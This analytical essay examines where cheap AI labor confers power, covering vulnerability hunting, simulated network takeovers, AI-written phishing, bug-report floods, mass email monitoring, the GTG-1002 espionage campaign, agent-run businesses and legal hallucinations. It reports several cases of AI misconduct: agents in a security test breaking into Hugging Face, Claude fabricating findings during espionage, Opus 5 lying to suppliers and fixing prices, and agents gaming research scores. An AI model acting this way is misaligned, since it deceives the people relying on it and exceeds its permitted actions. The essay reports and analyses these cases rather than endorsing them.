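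Anthropic tested this kind of judgment by showing models real research sessions up to the point where a researcher had chosen a next step. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time when the researcher's choice had led to a detour, but preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time when the researcher's choice had been strong. A model's advice may help a researcher who is stuck, but following it every time would replace many good decisions with worse ones.

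#### Computing power and budgets

More ideas and faster coding lead to more experiments, which need chips. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown, so agents do not explain all of the increase. When OpenAI restricted research on Astra in August, chip use for that work fell by 59.2% in a week, and research on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, so agents that produce more experiments would lengthen the queue unless they also choose better ones.

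Other companies began using AI heavily before they questioned whether it was worth the cost. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens every day* reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped employees' spending. The consulting firm Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks such as turning PDF files into slides.

#### Demand

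Software has become cheaper to write, but customers don't have more time to use it. Demirer and colleagues tracked four large marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. New apps have multiplied on most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four. A growing share of new apps fail to reach even a modest audience.

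Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the added apps are poor or people need more time to find them. Either way, a developer who uses agents to release twice as many apps may mostly be competing for the same users. This is less of a problem for a company that builds tools for its own staff, because it can decide which tools they use.

### Automated review and redesigned work

Companies can respond to these limits by giving agents more of the later stages. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Towards the end of the study, the company began to let AI approve some changes without a person, which shortened the wait.

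This is encouraging evidence for automated review, but reversals reflect only the most obvious failures. A hidden security flaw or a program that becomes harder to maintain may take years to show up in these figures. The company's rule for labeling changes as AI-written is also unknown and may favor safer changes.

Anthropic has an AI reviewer read every proposed change to its code. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. Human reviewers had missed all of those bugs, so the result is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer to human ones. It is much weaker evidence for replacing people, since the test did not count the bugs that human reviewers had caught and the AI would have missed.

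Agents can take over other support work. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding them so that its members could improve other systems.

Reorganising work takes time, which may be why early measurements found small gains. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI. In a separate month-by-month analysis, output was 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and twice that level after nine. He and colleagues compare this with the computers companies bought between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only once firms had changed how they worked. But the models also improved during those nine months, and the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from that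 of developers' growing experience.

On GitHub, there is little sign so far that the most independent agents have removed the later bottlenecks. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10% and agents working alongside a developer by a further 20%, which accounts for the full 30% rise. Agents that work alone therefore appear to have added little to releases, although they raised the number of commits considerably. Many teams had only just begun using these agents, and a newer generation may do better.

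Agents are also starting to contribute to research ideas. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

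Herbold's simulation suggests what a fully reorganised software team might look like. With the most capable and cheapest agents, developers spend 88 to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs and leave most new features to agents. These teams can work faster than any all-human team could. At realistic speeds, however, the cheapest teams still spend more on developers than on agents. By contrast, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use in October, at list prices, cost more than a $500,000 salary.

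## Where cheap work in bulk brings power

A software company gains from its agents' code only after someone has checked it, released it and found users for it. Some routes to power require fewer such steps. A person searching a program for a security flaw can ignore a thousand failed searches if one succeeds, and a fraudster loses almost nothing on messages that nobody answers. Bulk work is most useful when a job divides into separate parts, results are easy to check and failures do little harm, but few routes meet all three conditions from start to finish.

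The table compares five routes. It values skilled work at $150 an hour, and reading or writing ordinary messages at $25.

| Route | Human cost | Model cost | Success rate | What limits it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | No comparable figure | Under $20,000 for about 1,000 searches of one system | 91% of reviewed findings were real | Fixing the flaws |
| Taking over a simulated company network | $3,000 | Roughly $200 to $2,600 per attempt | 30 to 60% | Defenders who respond |
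| Writing personal messages | $4 each | 3.5 cents each | Same as human experts in one trial | Attention and distrust |
| Sending reports of flaws | No comparable figure | $315 for 3,560 findings | 11% confirmed in one batch of 45 | New rules from recipients |
| Reading a million emails | $175,000 | $1,300 | No public figure | False alarms |

### Finding flaws in software

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software's makers meant to prevent. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find vulnerabilities in important software before attackers did. The partners found more than ten thousand serious ones in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as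 it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The security company Palo Alto Networks likened less than three weeks of work with frontier models to a full year of testing by specialists.

Searching for software flaws meets all three conditions unusually well. Agents can search different parts of a program separately, and a failed search wastes only tokens. A model can often prove that a flaw is real by building a working demonstration, which an engineer can check right away.

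*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and found a flaw in code from 1998. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so $20,000 is the fairer price. The same money would buy 133 hours of a specialist's time. Nobody knows whether a specialist would have found the flaw in that time, though people had missed it for decades.

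Anthropic gives no cost per finding for Glasswing as a whole. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that the project includes up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If the partners had spent all of it in the first month, ten thousand findings would have cost $10,000 each, not counting staff time, though the true figure is probably far lower.

Newly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI doubts that a better model explains the whole increase, because spending on the search had also jumped and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a data-transfer program that people and AI tools had already examined heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

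### From finding to fixing

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. By late May the model had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as serious. Open-source projects often depend on a few volunteers, who could not keep up with the reports. They had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

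The backlog has since grown. By 2 November, Anthropic's public list had 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In the previous eight weeks, the list had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, calls this a "staggering failure".

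That verdict is too harsh. VulnCheck itself counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so the list probably misses many fixes. It also leaves out what Glasswing's partners found in their own software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that people had reviewed about 6,000 of the 37,966 by October, so most of them are only candidates.

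But Anthropic's claimed accuracy, now 94.2%, also makes the findings look better than they are. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate counts duplicates as real, along with flaws that reviewers confirm but maintainers decline to fix. The rate measures how often a reported flaw exists, so a report can count as accurate even if nobody needed it.

Companies that own their code fix it much faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts more than 5,100 Microsoft fixes so far this year. The November batch had 1,093, compared with a monthly average of about 100 a year earlier. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix the vulnerabilities. Open-source projects may need money more than vulnerability reports. TNW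 (2026) reports that in August Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for defending them, although a person must still approve every patch from its scans.

Attackers use few of these flaws. Companies and researchers registered some 95,000 vulnerabilities this year, while the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited grew by 217, or about one for every 440 registered. VulnCheck found attacks on two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. These shares understate the danger, because some attacks go unnoticed and fixes may have prevented others. Still, defenders can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will use, so they have to deal with hundreds for each one that matters.

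Defenders can avoid some of that work by removing code that attackers could reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an Anthropic study of 25 projects, which argues that hunting for individual flaws scales poorly. After Anthropic reported its results, the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-access program, put about 20% of its code out of reach of users who have not logged in. Attackers who have not logged in can no longer exploit flaws in that code, including undiscovered ones.

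### Taking over a network

A flaw gives an attacker at most one step into a system, and a full takeover needs many. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in six of ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

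If all 32 steps were equally hard, raising the reliability of each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the number of completed attacks, from three in ten attempts to six.

AISI gives no cost, but it allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview's list price was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, according to *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible*. If the model read 113 tokens for each one it wrote, as the agents on the Bun project did, an attempt using all 100 million tokens would cost about $2,600. Discounts for text the model has already read would lower that a lot. The Bun agents, which ran a different Anthropic model, cost about $2.10 per million tokens overall. At that rate, a full attempt would cost about $210.

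At a 60% success rate, a completed attack would then cost between $350 and $4,300, while 20 hours of an expert's time costs $3,000, so the model may not be cheaper. Its larger advantage is that an attacker can start a hundred attempts without finding a hundred experts.

The simulated network was also an easy target. The model began with access to it, no defenders responded, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. In a real network, a failed attempt can alert the owner, who may then block all later attempts. Ten independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, but if the first failure locks the attacker out, the chance stays at 30%.

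Attackers can partly avoid this by trying many separate networks, as a state-backed group did with Claude agents in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Bulk attempts are therefore more dangerous to the many poorly protected systems than to a single well-guarded one. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks, but does not claim to know how it would perform against strong defences.

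The largest known group of attacking agents acted without an attacker's direction. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's review, there were about 1,200 agents, and about 700 of them took part. Their running cost is not public. One instance of GPT-6 Astra writing without pause produces $9 of output an hour at list price. At that rate, 700 agents would cost $6,300 an hour, as much as 42 professionals.

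Owners can run the same kind of attack on their own networks, and a failed attempt has few consequences for them. They can repeat it every night, ignore the alarms it sets off and fix any weaknesses it finds. But they need staff to make the repairs, and small organisations with weak defences are the least likely to have them.

### Persuasion and fraud

A model can write personal messages at very little cost. If it reads 2,000 tokens about someone and writes a 300-token message, that costs 3.5 cents at GPT-6 Astra's standard price, or $35,000 for a million people. A person who charges $25 an hour and spends ten minutes on each message would cost about $4.2 million for the same number.

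AI no longer seems to be worse than human experts at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Phishing messages, which trick people into clicking a link or giving away information, show a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in emails that AI had researched and written for them. Emails by human experts did equally well, while 12% of recipients clicked on a link in a generic message. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates could differ from these by 20 points, and the models tested are now old. An attacker also has to do much more after a click to steal anything.

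Fraud needs very few successes. If a fraudster gains G from each victim and each message costs c, the campaign makes money when the share of recipients who fall for it exceeds

c ÷ G

If a successful scam brings in $500, a message that costs 3.5 cents pays off if it fools one recipient in about 14,000, while one that takes a person ten minutes to write has to fool one in 120. Cheap writing therefore makes it worthwhile for fraudsters to send tailored messages to people they previously had no reason to single out. The sender loses almost nothing by guessing wrong about a recipient, and other people bear the harm.

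Scale is less useful for winning influence, because people's attention is limited. Suppose someone receives 100 unsolicited messages a week and reads 20. Each message has a 20% chance of being read. If every sender uses AI to write ten times as many, the person receives 1,000 and still reads 20, so each message's chance falls to 2%. Every campaign pays for ten times as many messages and reaches about the same number of people. Demirer and colleagues found something similar in app stores, where new apps multiplied but their total use did not rise.

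The first sender to increase its output gains an advantage until the others follow. If people also learn to distrust messages from strangers, response rates fall for everyone, including honest charities and campaigns. A comparison between AI and professional canvassers measures persuasion only among people who are already listening, so it can't show how many would keep listening if such messages arrived every hour. Bulk persuasion probably works best for a sender who already has an audience, such as the owner of a popular chatbot or social network.

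Banks can use the same cheap labor to read and question suspicious payments. At one Glasswing partner, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Banks have an advantage because a fraudster who has persuaded a victim still has to get the money out, and the bank can hold the payment while it checks.

### Reports that cost more to read than to write

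Bulk work can also exert power by using up other people's time, as happened to the curl project without any deliberate attack. Its small team maintains a program with an estimated 30 billion installations, and from 2019 it paid rewards to people who reported vulnerabilities. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the rewards would stop on 31 January 2026.

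People had been using AI to write long, confident reports of flaws that did not exist. According to LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg first asked submitters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day.

Reports kept coming after the rewards ended, and they got much better. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, curl was receiving about ten a day for days at a time. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he writes that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that good reports take longer than bad ones. If each takes four hours, ten reports a day would occupy five full-time people.

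He also quotes figures from Contrast Security for an AI scan of a large business application, which cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. Contrast Security sells security software and has an interest in a high figure, but half an hour per finding is well below Stenberg's estimate.

Anthropic's free scanner, OSS Scanner, shows how much of this work falls on the recipient even when the reports are sound. It sends findings to projects that have signed up, with no human review first. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that of the 45 findings sent to curl as vulnerabilities in November, five were vulnerabilities, all minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the problem it warned about. In total, 91% of the reports identified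 real problems, but only 11% identified vulnerabilities.

Findings rated as serious are more reliable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that human testers assessed 97 findings, across 48 projects, that an early version of the scanner had rated as serious. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but already known, and one was invalid. Curl's results were probably worse because the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings as minor and earlier tools had caught the easy bugs.

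Someone who wanted to obstruct an organisation could deliberately flood it with submissions. A regulator, court or complaints office that must answer every submission has the same problem as curl. The resulting delay can be valuable to a company facing an investigation, but it does not by itself give anyone money or control.

Recipients can also change the rules. Curl now limits each contributor to two open code proposals at a time. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explains that people must now report less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that more volunteers can help assess them. He accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

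A refundable deposit would make senders bear more of the cost. With a $50 deposit and an 11% confirmation rate, someone who submitted all 3,560 findings from the $315 scan would expect to lose about $158,000. The deposit might also deter a volunteer with one genuine report. Public bodies such as courts and regulators have less freedom than curl because they often cannot charge people or turn them away.

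### Reading other people's messages

Governments and employers that want to read everyone's messages have long lacked enough people to do it. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price, reading a million emails of 100 words each costs about $1,300, or half that if the work can wait. A person reading 238 words a minute would need 7,000 hours to read them, which costs $175,000 at $25 an hour. Agencies that monitor communications don't usually publish their costs or error rates, so this comparison uses list prices and leaves out the cost of obtaining the messages.

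The emails can all be read in parallel, but checking the results can be expensive. Suppose one email in 10,000 is relevant, and the model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million emails, it would flag 90 relevant ones and about 10,000 irrelevant ones. If an investigator spends half an hour on each flagged email, the review costs about $126,000, nearly 100 times as much as the model's reading.

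False alarms limit the use of a monitor when they harm whoever runs it. A bank that blocks honest customers' payments loses their business, so it has to review its flags. When a government punishes people without checking, those people suffer for its errors instead of the government. People who know that a machine reads everything may also be more careful about what they write, so monitoring can increase control even when its flags are usually wrong.

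### Research with a quick check

Bulk attempts are useful in research when something other than a researcher can judge the results. Software can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and a wrong proof harms nobody. In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported running a Gemini system on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

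They resolved 13. Eight already had solutions in older publications, which left five solutions that seemed new, or 0.7% of the total. If each attempt had cost $10, a new solution would have cost $1,400 in computing, enough to pay a professional for about nine hours. But experts had to check the solutions because they were not formal proofs, and also had to search for earlier ones. The researchers concluded that the problems had remained open mostly because they were obscure. Models are now much better at mathematics, and formal proofs would remove part of the checking, though people would still have to judge whether a result is important.

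A faster algorithm or a better way to train models can bring its owner much power, which a theorem rarely does. Computers can often score these algorithms and methods too, but the scores are less trustworthy than proofs. Wen and colleagues found that some of their agents gamed the score and that one of the best methods gained almost nothing on a production model. The next limit is therefore testing at full scale, which uses scarce chips and can't be done in bulk.

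### Advantages that rivals can buy

A rival can rent most of this labor at the same price. AISLE (2026), a small security company, reports finding 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities that curl fixed in its October release, after frontier AI systems had examined the code. The claim comes from a press release, but Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had asked for the review and praises it there. He also credits AISLE's "team of skilled humans", so the results didn't come from cheap AI labor alone.

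Other researchers also soon find the flaws that AI discovers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) quotes OpenSSH's developers, who have several times seen a second researcher independently find a flaw that AI had already identified. They now release fixes more often. Duplicates on Anthropic's list rose from two to 1,670 in eight weeks, though a change in how Anthropic labels them may explain some of the increase.

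Early access can give a temporary lead. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning known flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The gap between them is four or five months, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic used that time to give selected defenders a head start, and it expected other companies to have similar models soon.

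A lead lasts only if its owner uses it to get something rivals cannot rent. A thief keeps stolen money or data after the security flaw is fixed, a government keeps its legal power to collect messages, and a social network keeps its audience. Chips are also hard to get quickly when supply is tight, so a developer that owns many can run more agents than a rival with the same budget.

For defenders, the lasting gain is a fix, which protects everyone who installs it whichever company has the best model. Suppose attackers and defenders each find a share q of the flaws in a program, independently of each other, and users receive and install fixes for a share r of those the defenders find. The share of flaws that attackers can use is

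q · (1 − q · r)

If defenders repair every flaw they find (r = 1), attackers can use 9% of all flaws when each side finds 10% of them, and also 9% when each side finds 90%, so better searching gives attackers no advantage in the end. If defenders repair only half of the flaws they find (r = 0.5), the same improvement in searching raises the attackers' share from 9.5% to 49.5%. The two sides often use the same tools and find the same flaws, which helps defenders, but even if both found the same 90%, attackers could still use the unrepaired half, or 45% of all flaws. Cheap searching therefore favours defenders who can repair their software quickly, but it favours attackers where a few volunteers have to make the repairs.

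## Where errors cancel the advantage of speed

A thousand failed searches for a flaw use only tokens. Once attackers find one, they have to exploit it without getting caught, and one clumsy move inside a network can end the operation. Many other routes to power have a similar stage, where a mistake does lasting damage, only an expert can judge the result, or everyone has to wait for a process that generating text can't speed up. The remedy depends on which of these is the obstacle.

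| Route | What cancels the speed | Better models | More attempts | More time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret operations | One mistake can expose the rest | Help | Add to the risk | Helps, but gives up the speed |
| Open-ended research | Only experts can judge the result | Probably help | Help only if experts can review them | Did not help in one test |
| Running a business | Losses carry over | Have helped a lot | Need money for each one | Builds customers and trust |
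| Law | A named person answers for errors | Help | Don't replace looking up the sources | Helps if a person spends it checking |
| Physical work | Cells, materials and transport set the pace | Help by avoiding failed attempts | Need more laboratories or machines | Is unavoidable |

### Operations that depend on secrecy

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into the networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At its busiest, it made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved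 the most important steps.

Anthropic gives two examples of how people and agents divided the work. The agent worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes in the first, compared with 2 to 6 hours and 5 to 20 minutes in the second. At those rates, one operator could supervise roughly 18 to 30 agents.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. So the operators had to check everything it claimed to have found, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

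Anthropic estimates that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. If that means people did a tenth to a fifth of the work they would have done without a model, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns. This gain is large, but much smaller than a speed of several operations per second would suggest. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes scepticism about the estimate, and Anthropic's report does not include the data needed to check it.

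Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the campaign's sustained activity eventually exposed it. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and warned the affected organisations. Because the agents ran on Anthropic's service, a single investigation could uncover attacks on many targets.

The more actions an intruder takes, the more likely a defender is to notice. If each action has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of alerting a defender, an intruder has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 actions unnoticed, but only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000. At three actions per second, an agent takes 10,000 actions in less than an hour. Working more slowly may attract less attention, but it gives up the speed advantage. A better model helps if it reaches the goal in fewer actions.

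Newer models probably make things up less often, since most of the serious software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview reported turned out to be real. Its success on the simulated company network shows that models have become much better at breaking in, but no defenders responded during the test, so it could not show whether models can stay hidden. Defenders can also use better models to look for intruders.

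### Research that only experts can judge

Agents do well on research problems that come with a score, but much research has none. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

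Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of API credit and a separate computing allowance. The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They liked the agents' early ideas, which resembled their own, but the agents had tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in 14 hours, then spent most of its remaining time arguing that none of the model's internal signals would work. The author who graded its paper called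 this a "proof by example" fallacy.

More time would probably not have helped; Kirgis and colleagues expect that a longer run would have produced a longer paper with the same weaknesses. Both agents used less than half of their API credit, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline. AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human authors, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

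Whether more attempts would help depends on the cost of expert review. Each agent spent roughly $1,000 to $1,200 on API credit, about the price of one day's skilled work. If a review takes two days and costs $2,400, an attempt and its review together cost up to $3,600. If a person would need 500 hours to do the research, at a cost of $75,000, the agent is cheaper as long as it succeeds more than about 5% of the time. At that rate, however, experts would spend about 40 days reviewing papers to find one good one, compared with about 63 days to do the research themselves.

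Two rejections don't show whether the true success rate is above or below 5%. Even an agent that succeeded half the time would fail both attempts a quarter of the time. The low scores and the similar mistakes across runs are stronger evidence of a real weakness.

AI reviewers could make bulk attempts practical if they could pick out the good papers. The agents' own AI reviewer accepted no draft in fifteen rounds of revision, but both final papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

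Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. The agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to develop the best one. But it found a real dataset to test its method on, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. More reasoning also helped, since trial runs of Opus 4.8 without it produced worse papers.

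The experiment has other weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI research will soon escape human control, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected their design and interpretation. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest models, because Anthropic limits what Claude Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research.

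METR's staff found none of the latest models' designs for new AI tests useful, but OpenAI's researchers developed some of their ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. Agents may therefore contribute useful ideas to human-led projects before they can lead projects themselves.

### Running a business

A business gets quick feedback on its sales, but one bad decision can leave less money for the next. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines that agents ran in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs' staff to restock the machines.

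In Project Vend, which Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, an AI agent's small errors compounded. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the agent could find suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock, but customers could exploit its discounts, and the first phase did not make a profit.

Thin profit margins make such errors expensive. Suppose a machine sells drinks for $3 that cost $2 each. If a customer talks the agent into a 25% discount, the profit on that drink falls from $1 to 25 cents. If the agent also spends $500 on something it can't sell, it needs 500 full-price sales to recover the money. In a related trial at a newspaper's offices, an agent with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism.

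The second phase of Project Vend went better. It introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model.

Simulated businesses make models easier to compare. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The agent's score is the average of five runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a competitive version from summer 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3.

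Staying coherent for a whole simulated year is a clear advance on the early trials, but the sum is still small, enough to pay for about 75 hours of skilled work at $150 an hour. The test's makers calculate that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the ordinary version. Competition lowers prices, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but there is probably still a lot of room for improvement.

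Opus 5's methods also make its result a poor guide to real business. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that the model broke 11 agreements with competitors, including some to fix prices, and lied to suppliers. A good reputation has little value in a simulation that ends after a year. In a real business, a supplier could refuse further orders, and a regulator could prosecute the owner for price-fixing.

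More attempts can help an owner who has enough capital. Suppose the owner gives 100 agents $1,000 each. If 90 lose everything and ten finish with Opus 5's balance, the owner turns $100,000 into about $112,000, before paying for tokens or for people to restock the machines. Tokens are a small part of the investment, because every new business also needs a site, stock and customers.

### Law and the cost of an invented case

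Language models sometimes invent court cases, and a lawyer who cites one has to answer to the judge for it. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

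Most of the fines are small. Of 587 US entries involving lawyers, 158 (27%) give a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000. Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes two hours and costs $300, and a lawyer who gets caught has a 27% chance of paying $3,000. Skipping the check then saves money unless courts catch at least 37% of unchecked briefs. The real rate is unknown because nobody counts the AI-assisted filings that go unchallenged.

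Courts can also impose penalties far more serious than the typical fine. In June 2026, a US appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He then cited invented cases in two more filings. The judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a trial, and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,878 in fees and costs.

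That lawyer had AI review his brief three times but never checked the citations himself. Human review can fail in the same way. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois brief that cited an invented case even though several partners had reviewed it. The lead lawyer said he did not consider checking cases to be part of his final review. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the lawyer who had used ChatGPT another $10,000.

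Many of these errors would be easy to catch. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 20% were false quotations and 26% misrepresented real cases. A program with access to a complete collection of judgments could catch nearly all of the first two kinds, which together make up 73% of the errors. For the rest, someone has to read the case and judge whether it supports the argument.

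Better tools also help, but their output still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites error rates of 17 to 33% for specialist legal research tools, but the figures come from a 2025 article about older systems. More recently, The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that specialist tools appear more reliable than general chatbots but still invent material.

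The number of court cases with AI errors may have peaked. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number fell worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Better models could explain the fall, but so could more careful lawyers or a delay in recording recent rulings. Even so, the United States had 574 cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

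Other people who prepare evidence face similar consequences. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a press investigation that found at least 25 affected cases this year. In one, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement designed to make the judge weep. The sentence stood, but the force removed the officer from frontline duty.

A law firm using AI can produce a hundred times as many drafts, but a lawyer can responsibly sign only as many as they can check. People who represent themselves, who account for 885 of the US entries, have no law licence to lose, and courts often only warn them. Someone who only wants to burden an opponent or a court may therefore still benefit from filing in bulk. Careless bug reports placed a similar burden on the curl project.

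### Work in the physical world

Factories, power stations and weapons all require physical work, and so does much of science. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet.

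In a trial of how much mid-2025 AI models helped people, four of the 77 participants with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The trial did not test autonomous agents, and its results may not apply to newer models.

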